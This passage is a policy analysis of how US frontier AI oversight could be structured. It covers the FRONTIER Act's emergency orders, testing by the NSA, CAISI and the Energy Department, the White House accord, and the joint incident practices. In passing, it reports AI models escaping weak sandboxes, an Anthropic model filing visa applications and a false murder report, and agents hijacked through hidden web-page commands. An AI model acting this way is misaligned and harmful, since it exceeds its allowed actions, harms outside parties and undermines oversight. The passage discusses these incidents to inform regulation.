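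Other politicians would go further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan has proposed an independent AI safety agency. Senator Mark Warner may chair the Senate Intelligence Committee, which oversees the spy agencies, from January, but he wants NIST, a civilian agency, to lead the testing.

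### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* pointed out that Congress had never formally authorised CAISI. The draft would have done so, giving it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 and letting it pay experts more than the normal government scale. CAISI's own standards would have stayed voluntary, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office. Federal and state attorneys general would have enforced the binding duties, which were to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and hire auditors licensed by CAISI.

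The draft would also have put a three-year block on state laws aimed at AI model development. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, opposed the draft for that reason. After seven weeks of comments, the sponsors narrowed that clause and introduced the Commerce parts of the draft as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Public Knowledge then called the new bill the best proposal so far, according to *ICYMI*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

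The FRONTIER Act puts a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in charge of writing the rules. Larger companies have more duties under the bill, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
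| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; pay for a yearly audit |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending over three years | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

The Under Secretary would have to consult the public on minimum requirements for the frameworks, which would make it harder for companies to promise very little. Loss of control would count as a reportable incident even if nobody was hurt, which closes the gap in SB 53. Fines for breaking these duties could reach $1 million per violation per day, but the Under Secretary could not impose them. The US attorney general or a participating state attorney general would have to seek them in court.

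### How an emergency order would work

The bill also lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Suppose the Secretary served a provisional order on Larkspur, the imaginary developer from the previous section, on 1 March. The Secretary would normally have to warn Larkspur first and let it fix the problem, unless there was no time.

Larkspur would have until 11 March to ask for a hearing. Commerce would then have 30 days to hold the hearing and decide, so the decision could come as late as 10 April. At the hearing, Commerce would have to show Larkspur all the information behind the order and prove that the evidence was adequate. The provisional order would lapse by 15 April unless the Secretary replaced it with a final one. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. Disobeying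 an order could cost Larkspur $10 million a day, and people who broke it wilfully could go to prison.

Larkspur could not challenge the provisional order in court before a final order replaced it, unless it argued that the law was unconstitutional. The bill requires the Secretary to publish final orders but not provisional ones. An 18-day shutdown like the one in June would fit within the 45 days, so it could end before a judge or the public saw the reasons. Larkspur would still be much better off than Anthropic was in June, because it would be told the basis for the order and the conditions for lifting it, and Congress would get a copy of the order within three days.

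The bill differs from Rasser's design on independence. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary and would have to consult that official, but would make the final decision alone. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the June letter, and the bill gives his office the emergency power. But the bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An administration that gave a different reason, such as foreign espionage, might still be able to use export controls.

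### Where the bills stand

Crowell & Moring reported that the FRONTIER Act had 11 cosponsors from both parties by mid-November. One of them, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, had pressed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models after the Hugging Face break-in (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). The sponsors were still revising the bill in late November.

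The main dispute is over whether the bill should override state laws. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in transparency, auditing and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would leave stricter state laws in force, but the full text had not appeared by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Technology companies want one national rule, so the change may reduce their support for the bill. It would also require someone to decide which state laws are stricter.

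Two other bills would empower different civilian bodies. The American Leadership in AI Act would establish CAISI within NIST by statute, but no committee has taken it up. The AI Kill Switch Act would let Homeland Security order a shutdown only after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials, and a company that defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026). The bill's main sponsor, Representative Ted Lieu, wants it passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January, after which every unfinished bill has to start again.

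Democrats will then control both chambers, by 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That makes these bills more likely to get a hearing. But President Trump can still veto them, and neither majority is large enough to override a veto without Republican votes.

### Speed, capture and secret evidence

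Sean Cairncross's complaint that regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours applies more to the FRONTIER Act's rules and frameworks than to its emergency orders. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the main rules, and large developers would have at least a year to publish their frameworks. Once the Act was law, an emergency order would not have to wait for either. Rasser makes a similar distinction in defending his 72-hour review, since officials would be checking one specific claim against tests they had already run, which is much quicker than examining an unfamiliar model.

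Cairncross has a better case against the bill's computing threshold, which the Under Secretary could raise but not lower. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same computing power, so a dangerous model may eventually need fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and then only Congress could bring it under the law.

Critics also expect regulatory capture, in which a civilian regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Rasser replies that private influence already decides outcomes. The June shutdown began when Amazon's chief executive reported a flaw in Anthropic's models to the Treasury Secretary, and no independent body had publicly confirmed the claim. To protect a new agency, Rasser would give its leaders fixed, staggered terms, restrict their moves to and from industry, and fund it from taxes instead of company fees. The draft Great American AI Act, by contrast, would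 have let CAISI charge large developers fees.

His reply shows that the existing arrangement is bad, but not that an agency would always be better, as he claims. Companies would have far more reason to influence an office that could hold up every major release. Many people in AI safety already consider CAISI too politicised to be a credible regulator. Rasser agrees that this is true of the present CAISI and says this is why it needs a statute. The safeguards would matter a great deal, and the FRONTIER Act leaves out the fixed terms.

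A harder objection to answer is that a civilian regulator might miss a danger that only intelligence agencies know about. Rasser proposes that the NSA lend staff to the regulator, which would also run its own classified computers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a civilian body, already enforces security rules whose details are secret. So a civilian regulator can probably see secret evidence if the intelligence agencies cooperate.

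Using that evidence against a company is harder. The FRONTIER Act's hearing clause requires Commerce to give the developer all the information it relied on, with no exception for classified material. If an order depended on an intercepted message, Commerce might have to choose between revealing a source and leaving out its best evidence. Congress could let lawyers with security clearances see the material on the company's behalf, as some courts already do. But the company's engineers, who would know best whether the claim about their model was right, might still not be allowed to read the material.

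## The case for dividing the work or relying on outside auditors

Several designs give neither civilian regulators nor security agencies all six powers. Their supporters argue that agencies with secret information are badly placed to judge a company in public, and that no organization should be the only one to grade a test it wrote. A security agency could describe the danger, an independent laboratory could test the model, and a civilian regulator could decide what the company must do.

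The usual objection is that dividing the work leaves nobody accountable. If a model escaped again, the laboratory could say it had passed on its results, the security agency could say it had only advised, and the regulator could say it had relied on both. How serious this problem is depends largely on who signs the final decision and who can overturn it.

### A civilian regulator that takes security advice

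The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the civilian regulator of American telecoms, has worked this way for years. Carriers need its authorisation to run lines for interstate or foreign communications, and it asks the Justice, Homeland Security and Defense departments to assess those with foreign owners. In 2021 it acted on their advice against China Telecom (Americas), the American subsidiary of a Chinese state-owned company.

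| Date | What the government did | What China Telecom did |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Justice, Homeland Security, State and other agencies recommended revoking the company's authorisations | |
| Soon afterwards | The FCC ordered the company to show why it should not start proceedings | Filed a 72-page brief with 15 exhibits |
| November 2020 | The government asked a district court to rule on its secret surveillance evidence | Argued for disclosure and lost |
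| December 2020 | The FCC opened full proceedings and invited public comment | Filed another 62 pages |
| November 2021 | The FCC revoked the authorisations and told the company to stop the services by January | Went to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, within two weeks |
| December 2022 | The D.C. Circuit upheld the revocation | |

China Telecom could read and answer the unclassified evidence but never saw the classified surveillance material. The FCC wrote in its order that the classified material supported its findings but was not necessary to them. Judge Edwards (2022), writing for the court in *China Telecom (Americas) Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission*, upheld the order on the unclassified evidence alone. The judges read the classified material in private to check for anything that might help the company and found nothing that would.

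This partly solves the FRONTIER Act's problem with secret evidence. A regulator can use intelligence to decide where to look, then build its case from material that the company is free to read. But there has to be enough of that material. China Telecom did not dispute that the Chinese government ultimately owned it, or that it could reroute American traffic through China. An AI developer would probably dispute the central claim, that its model is dangerous. Edwards saw no need for a live hearing partly because the two sides disagreed about law and policy rather than facts, so a developer contesting a test result would have a better claim to a live hearing.

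The process was also slow. The FCC took about 19 months to act on the agencies' recommendation, and a developer can release several models in that time, so an AI regulator would also need an emergency power, such as the one in the FRONTIER Act.

The FCC could also revoke a licence, whereas AI developers need no licence to release a model. In a 2007 letter to the Justice Department, the FBI and Homeland Security, China Telecom promised to take all practicable measures to protect American records and to report certain applications. Its international authorisations were conditional on its complying with the letter. The court agreed that the company had breached the letter in two ways, and held that this alone justified the revocation.

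This design does well on answerability. The FCC signed the order, explained it and defended it in court, and it could not have excused a mistake by saying that the Justice Department had recommended it. However, the FCC may not really make up its own mind. It followed the agencies' advice against another Chinese carrier, China Mobile, in 2019 (D.C. Circuit, 2023). It also revoked China Unicom's authorisations, which the Ninth Circuit upheld by two votes to one in *China Unicom (Americas) Ops. v. FCC* (Collins, 2024). The three companies were so alike that this record proves little about its independence. But the FCC defers to the security agencies and the courts defer to both, so a weak assessment could pass through much of the process before anyone examined it closely.

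### Research centres between developers and the NSA

Under the June order, the NSA's director both sets the classified threshold and decides which models pass it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outsider with the right technical knowledge is there to catch a mistake. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These centres do long-term research for the government but are not government departments. The candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and parts of MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses.

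The centres already have secure buildings, cleared staff and experience in AI and cybersecurity. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the companies whose models they would test. A centre would examine the model and report to the government, but cleared officials would still make the final decision. Under the proposal, NIST would also consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for the "trusted partners" who get models early, so that an organisation such as a rural hospital could at least find out whether it qualified.

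The centres would be independent of the developers but much less independent of the NSA, because they rely on contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. A centre that repeatedly contradicted the NSA might worry about its next contract. The extra step would also take up part of a review period that lasts at most 30 days.

The proposal leaves responsibility clearly with the NSA's director. But if a centre judged a model harmless and the director labelled it "covered" anyway, the public would not hear of the disagreement. It would help to require the director to explain any such departure in writing to the developer and the congressional intelligence committees. The proposal keeps the review voluntary, so it would improve the tests but give no one the power to require them.

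### Testing by the Energy Department

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would assign AI evaluation to the Energy Department, a civilian department that also designs and maintains nuclear weapons. Its national laboratories have supercomputers, weapons scientists and long experience handling classified information, so the department combines civilian and security work more thoroughly than any other candidate for the role.

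The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as the FRONTIER Act. Their developers would have to join the department's testing programme and hand over what it asked for, which could include the model's code, training data and weights. A developer that refused could not release the model, and would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day if it did. About a year after the bill became law, the department would also have to recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress.

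As introduced, the bill requires a company to have its model tested but does not specify what happens if the model does badly. A developer that cooperated fully could apparently release a model that alarmed the testers, unless some other law stopped it. The department would be clearly answerable for the quality of its tests, but nobody would be responsible for acting on the results. Congress could fix this by combining the bill with the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, so that the Energy Department tested and the Commerce Department decided. Both bills will lapse on 3 January unless Congress passes them first.

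The Energy Department is also eager to use AI. In August it signed an agreement with NIST to advance AI work under the Genesis Mission, a government programme for AI in science, ExecutiveGov reported.

### An industry body under the Securities and Exchange Commission

American brokers answer to a private body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Firms that deal with the public generally have to join. FINRA writes rules for its members, inspects them, and can fine them or expel them from the business. Federal law authorises FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the civilian regulator of financial markets, must approve its rules, as the law professor Andrew Tuch explained in Le360's *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google travaillent à un régulateur de l’IA* (2026). A broker can appeal against a penalty to the SEC and then to a federal court.

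On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI. Developers would submit their models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous hacking, biological and deceptive abilities. Submission would be voluntary at first and later required for release in the United States. The companies would pay, and the board would consist of independent technical experts and people from open-source AI. Constantin (2026) reported in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* that the body could also slow the whole industry if necessary.

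Three days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan inside the administration. According to the article, which Claims Journal reprinted, a new AI regulator would report to the SEC, and AI companies and Wall Street firms would help set its standards. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the plan, but President Trump had not yet seen it. What the regulator would test, who would pay for it and what exactly the SEC would do were apparently still undecided.

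Former officials from both civilian and national-security agencies thought the model could work. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's former chief AI officer, and Elham Tabassi, NIST's former chief AI adviser, wrote with Kat Duffy that the details would matter more than the choice of institution. They worried most about industry funding. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and the public stopped trusting the ratings. The three would therefore let AI companies pay for shared testing tools but keep industry money out of the process that defines "safe".

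They also pointed out that no FINRA inspection has ever produced a national-security secret. A body with early access to every leading model would produce them regularly, which would make it one of the most valuable espionage targets in the world. It would need the security agencies' protection and could end up under their control.

Administration officials circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation, but it had stalled by late August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The companies carried on without the government. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan,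 2026) reported that by the end of the month the three had named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

An authority without SEC oversight would lack what makes FINRA accountable. Le360 reported that the authority would probably need a law anyway, because competitors who agree on common limits risk being accused of running a cartel. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a small group of companies should not write the rules for everyone.

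The table compares the four designs. The last column assumes that Congress would give an AI body the powers FINRA has over brokers.

| | Regulator with security advice | Research centres and the NSA | Energy Department | FINRA-style body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the standard | Regulator | NSA | Energy Department | The body, with SEC approval |
| Demand information | Regulator | Nobody | Energy Department | The body |
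| Test or inspect | Security agencies assess the danger | Research centres | Energy Department | The body |
| Decide on a breach | Regulator | Nobody; the NSA decides only which models are covered | Energy Department, if a company refuses testing | The body |
| Order a remedy | Regulator | Nobody | Nobody, except by blocking a company that refuses testing | The body |
| Punish | Regulator | Nobody | Fines for refusing testing | The body |
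| Overturn a decision | Courts | Nobody outside the government | Courts | The SEC, then courts |

### The White House accord

The administration chose a much lighter arrangement. On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

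Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether they break into computer systems. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and so should an outside auditor. An independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

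Large listed companies already have much the same four layers for their accounts: internal financial controls, internal auditors, an outside audit firm and an audit committee of the board. Jay Clayton, who now oversees the administration's AI policy, chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020 and will know the arrangement well. But the accord lacks three features of financial auditing: the law requires the audits, the company does not write the accounting standards, and a separate board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal, inspects the auditors. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) noted that the accord sets no penalties and leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply.

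Under the accord, the company holds nearly all of the six powers. It writes the standard, picks the auditor and decides through its own board what to fix, and nobody has the power to punish violations.

The signatories agreed that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The newsletter article *Incumbent Advantage* suggests that the companies want this. They already have safety teams and outside evaluations, so a similar law would cost them little and burden smaller rivals. Congress might write the law that way, but it doesn't have to. The FRONTIER Act, for instance, requires audits only from developers above high revenue and spending thresholds.

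### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the task force on 4 October and put Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge. Its other leaders are FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. It reports to Trump and Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It has 120 days, until around 1 February 2027, to send the president its recommendations on overseeing AI.

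The task force tested its authority almost immediately. Anthropic told the government that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a State Department web form during testing, and Philadelphia police said they had received a false murder report from another of its models. The task force demanded that Anthropic be fully transparent with everyone affected and repair the harm. It also said it would not tolerate late reports or inadequate repairs from any company, according to TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*. MeriTalk reported that Clayton later said officials had told Anthropic to help the affected organizations repair their systems.

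Anthropic published an account of several of the incidents, so an informal demand from the director of national intelligence can get results, at least from a company already under public scrutiny. But nobody decided whether Anthropic had broken a rule, and if the company had refused, the task force would have had to find another agency with a law to enforce. Having an intelligence chief and a consumer regulator on one committee makes that easier, but it also makes it harder to tell afterwards who made the decision.

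### The dates set on 3 December

The accord originally had no deadlines, but the six companies agreed to some with the task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

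A company that misses a date faces no stated penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the White House has named no body to enforce it. The company mainly risks embarrassment and displeasing officials who have other powers, such as export controls and government contracts. The FTC could perhaps argue that a company deceived its customers if it advertised a safety audit and never had one. That would be a new use of consumer law, and it would work only against a company that made the promise publicly and clearly.

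Most of the promises would be hard to break in any case. Each company writes its own minimum standards and does not have to publish them, so outsiders could not tell whether they were any good. It is easier to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing. De Mooy wrote in August that a real governance process has published thresholds, time limits, clear outcomes and someone accountable. Of these, the December dates supply only some of the time limits. China Telecom also made promises to the government, in a letter of assurances, but it lost its authorisations partly for breaking them.

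The auditors also have problems. The best-known evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, are small and mostly non-profit. According to a CNBC report in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), it is unsettled who will pay them, how much they will see and whom they will report to. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, auditors depend on AI company employees who are willing to talk to them, and a voluntary accord gives those employees no legal protection.

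Outside audits could still be useful before Congress acts. A competent auditor with real access might have noticed last summer's weak sandboxes, though Illinois will not require audits until 2028. But an auditor who finds a serious problem can tell only the company, unless the contract says otherwise. An audit can make the company answerable only if someone with power over the company receives the report.

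### The joint incident practices

The voluntary incident practices of 16 October are an example of civilian and security bodies sharing work. CAISI wrote them with the NSA's AI security centre and CISA, drawing on NIST's existing guidance for cyber incidents and on CAISI's experience of testing models. A group from NIST's industry consortium commented on the text.

The three bodies produced one document, so companies do not have to reconcile conflicting advice. They also agreed on some demanding points: senior leaders should approve the level of risk before a training run or test starts or resumes, and a company should confirm that its monitoring and shutdown systems work before restarting its agents. The document also covers near misses, which matter because OpenAI had noticed some of its models' messages weeks before the Hugging Face break-in.

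The division of work is less clear when something goes wrong. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* explains that companies should report cyber incidents to CISA where the law requires it, and should voluntarily tell CAISI and the NSA about control incidents and near misses. Three bodies may therefore receive reports of the same event, and none of them can order the company to act.

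Which reports a company should make also depends on the cause of the incident. National Law Review explains that if an attacker hijacks an agent by hiding commands in a web page, the agent's actions count as instructed, so the event is mainly an ordinary cybersecurity matter and not a control incident. That definition makes sense, but on the first day a hijacked agent may look the same as one that misbehaved by itself, and the company might need weeks to find out which it has.

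Such delays harm people outside the company. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga counted roughly 30 cases that four AI developers disclosed between July and October. About half had reached other parties' systems. OpenAI told Australia about one breach 84 days after it happened. NIST's practices are written for developers and do little to help the affected organisations, though they advise telling the public as early as feasible.

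MeriTalk reported that Clayton's task force is considering mandatory reporting. Much of the confusion would go away if a rule named one agency to receive every report, whatever the cause, and made that agency responsible for warning the victims. The other two agencies could still help with the investigation.

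## Expertise, and how each kind of body has enforced safety in other industries

An agency that received all incident reports would need staff who could understand them, and there is no agreement on which agency has such staff. Gold, citing anonymous sources, reported in August that some officials favoured the NSA, while others considered CAISI the only agency properly staffed for testing and thought the NSA's rules on sensitive information would complicate the work. VandeHei wrote in December, without giving a source, that only the NSA has the skill and staff to attack the top models in tests and to handle a sudden encryption crisis.

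Older industries have a longer public record than AI does. Auditors have spent decades recording how many inspections different agencies carried out, how long companies waited, and what inspectors missed.

### CAISI's money, staff and results

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Associated Press gave the same figure in November, and it fits both Gold's figure of less than $15 million a year and Rasser's total for the years since 2024. CAISI has roughly 30 staff, about a third as many as Britain's AI Security Institute.

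A bill that the House science committee approved in June would give CAISI $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, told a hearing in July that CAISI needed closer to $100 million. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, agreed that it needed more money to recruit testers and wanted them to serve "tours of duty". That would keep the staff's knowledge current, but some testers would be testing models from companies they had just left or hoped to join.

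In May, CAISI announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, but it soon deleted the announcement at the White House's request. The announcement gave no breakdown, so an "evaluation" could mean a quick check of one ability or several weeks of work. Experts from other agencies comment on the tests through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI runs.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* offers some evidence on CAISI's expertise. It credits CAISI with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. But when OpenAI and Anthropic published test results for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, they listed several flaws that the British institute had found and none that CAISI had found. This is the best public comparison of the two institutes' results, and it does not favour CAISI, though CAISI may have passed on its findings privately or found things that it could not publish.

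CAISI also keeps losing people. The White House removed CAISI's director, Collin Burns, after four days in April. His successor resigned within months, and the head of NIST now runs CAISI as acting director. Transformer's July article named Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, as CAISI's head of AI safety, but by late August Gold was describing him as a former adviser. The administration's plan in October to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, reported in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), would remove about a tenth of the staff.

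### What is known about the NSA's testing

Tens of thousands of military staff, civilians and contractors work at the Fort Meade, Maryland, compound that houses the NSA's headquarters, VandeHei reported. The government has not said how many of them test AI models. In August, NSA deputy director Tim Kosiba spoke about the voluntary reviews but would not confirm that any developer had given the agency an unreleased model, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*.

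In the best-documented exercise, American intelligence agencies worked with Anthropic to run its Mythos model against the government's own classified systems. The model identified weaknesses within hours, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Senator Mark Warner, citing the NSA's director, told a Senate hearing that the model "broke into almost all" of the classified systems. The official who spoke to the Associated Press cautioned that identifying a weakness did not mean the model could exploit it in that time.

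No civilian laboratory could have run this test, because none has those networks. But the test mainly measured how secure the networks were. Experience of defending networks only partly prepares someone to assess whether a model will leave its sandbox or hide what it is doing.

The NSA has also been short of equipment. In May the New York Times reported that a lack of advanced chips was limiting the agencies' ability to test or even use the newest models on classified networks, according to Key4biz's *Chip AI, la Casa Bianca prepara 9 miliardi per l'intelligence*. These networks cannot connect to the public internet, so the agencies cannot rent ordinary cloud computers. The White House approved a $9 billion request for chips, which Congress still had to fund, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*. That is 900 times CAISI's annual budget, although the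 request was for the agencies' use of AI in general. Even with the money, contractors would need a long time to build suitable data centres.

The NSA's expertise is clearest in encryption. VandeHei reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI of unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The NSA was well placed to judge how serious this was. The administration asked the companies to pause the work, though it is unclear whether all of them did, and the NSA warned the public sooner than the companies had expected.

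However, officials learned of the problem from the companies. A Semafor column argued in August that the private sector has far more knowledge of AI safety than government does. If so, either kind of enforcer would depend for expertise on the companies it is supposed to check.

### Weapons plants that regulated themselves

The nuclear weapons complex is the closest American example of a secretive weapons programme enforcing safety. The Energy Department and its predecessors owned the plants, hired contractors to run them, wrote most of their safety rules and checked compliance themselves. The department was formally civilian, but this part of it existed to make bombs and kept many of its records secret.

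The Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had used mercury to make material for hydrogen bombs. In 1983 the Department of Energy released figures, kept secret since 1977, that put the amount of mercury lost or unaccounted for at about 2.4 million pounds. Two environmental groups, the Legal Environmental Assistance Foundation and the Natural Resources Defense Council, sued the Energy Secretary, Donald Hodel. The department argued that the Atomic Energy Act exempted Y-12 from the federal law on hazardous waste. In *LEAF v. Hodel* (1984), a federal district court rejected that argument and found that the plant was also discharging pollutants without the required water permits. The ruling made it much harder for the department to keep civilian environmental regulators out of its plants.

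On 6 June 1989, agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) searched Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons, for evidence of environmental crimes. The contractor, Rockwell International, pleaded guilty in 1992 to ten offences and paid $18.5 million. The Department of Energy had supervised Rockwell for years while paying it performance bonuses.

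Congress had already created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 as an outside check on the Energy Department. The board started work in October 1989. Its members and engineers have security clearances but do not work for the department. They can inspect plants and demand information. They cannot fine anyone or close a plant, but the Energy Secretary has to respond publicly to each of their recommendations.

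The weapons programme employed some of the best nuclear scientists in the world, so a lack of expertise probably doesn't explain its failures. The people in charge needed the plants to keep producing, and secrecy kept outsiders from seeing the resulting harm. The NSA has a weaker conflict of interest, since it doesn't own Anthropic or OpenAI or set their production targets. But it wants to use their models, and no outside board of technical experts reviews its judgements about them. The safety board is evidence that Congress could set up such a review without making secrets public.

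### Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission

Civil nuclear power began under a similar arrangement. A 1954 law required the Atomic Energy Commission, which also made nuclear weapons, to promote private reactors and regulate their safety. At public hearings in the early 1970s, government researchers testified that the commission had discouraged them from voicing doubts about emergency cooling systems.

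In October 1974 Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission. The work of promoting nuclear power and developing weapons went to one agency, which became part of the Energy Department in 1977. The regulatory staff moved to a new civilian body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), so the NRC already had experts when it opened in January 1975. A civilian AI regulator could begin in the same way, by taking over CAISI's staff and perhaps some of the NSA's testers.

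Staff who moved from the Atomic Energy Commission to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) brought their old habits with them. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, a presidential commission under John Kemeny found that the old agency's promotional attitude still influenced the NRC. The NRC then made large changes, including stationing its own inspectors at every plant. Separating the regulator from the promoter was probably necessary, but the regulator changed how it worked only after a serious accident.

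### Two programmes for the same chemicals

A tank of ammonia can kill people nearby if a valve fails or if someone blows it up. The EPA has regulated the risk of accidents since the 1990s through its Risk Management Program. The Department of Homeland Security regulated the risk of attacks from 2007 to 2023 through the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards. The Homeland Security programme is a useful comparison because it had a security mission and kept facilities' security information from the public. But Homeland Security is a civilian department, so the comparison does not show what happens when an intelligence agency is in charge.

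| | EPA accident programme | Homeland Security programme |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities covered | Roughly 12,000 | About 2,900 rated high-risk in 2015 |
| Staff | 35 inspectors in 2020, including contractors | 242 posts in 2012, including office staff |
| Inspections | 625 a year in 2012, later 284 | About 160 a month before the programme lapsed |
| Main weakness that auditors found | Too few inspections | Years of delay in approving security plans |
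| Position since July 2023 | Still in force | No authority to enforce |

Under the Homeland Security programme, the operator of any site holding at least a threshold amount of any of 322 chemicals had to describe the site on an online form. Officials used the answers to identify high-risk sites and rank them in four tiers. Operators of high-risk sites then wrote security plans, which officials approved before inspecting whether the operators followed them.

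The programme started badly. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed it after the press obtained an internal memo in which the programme's director said it could not hire people with the right skills, had made its reviews too complicated and had not yet worked out how to inspect for compliance. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2013) put spending from 2007 to 2012 at about $442 million and estimated that reviewing the roughly 3,120 remaining plans would take another seven to nine years. It also found that the risk rankings mostly reflected how many people an attack might kill and ignored how vulnerable each site was. By November 2013 the department had inspected and approved 362 plans, covering about 8% of regulated facilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Implementation of Chemical Facility* (2014).

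The review process then improved, as teams of experts began reviewing different parts of a plan at the same time instead of one after another. The Washington Times (2015) reported that about 900 plans remained by April 2015 and that GAO expected the department to finish them within a year.

The rankings still depended on what companies reported about themselves. GAO recorded in 2015 that about 37,000 facilities had submitted data. Some of it was wrong. One site with more than 200,000 pounds of ammonia reported that the danger would extend 0.9 miles, but the auditors calculated at least 2.4. An AI enforcer would face the same problem if it relied on developers to say which of their models were dangerous.

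The EPA's programme had the opposite problem, with workable rules but very few inspections. In 2009 its inspector general found that more than half of the high-risk facilities had never been inspected, according to EHS Today's *EPA Inspector General*. At 162 of the uninspected sites, a worst-case accident could have affected more than 100,000 people.

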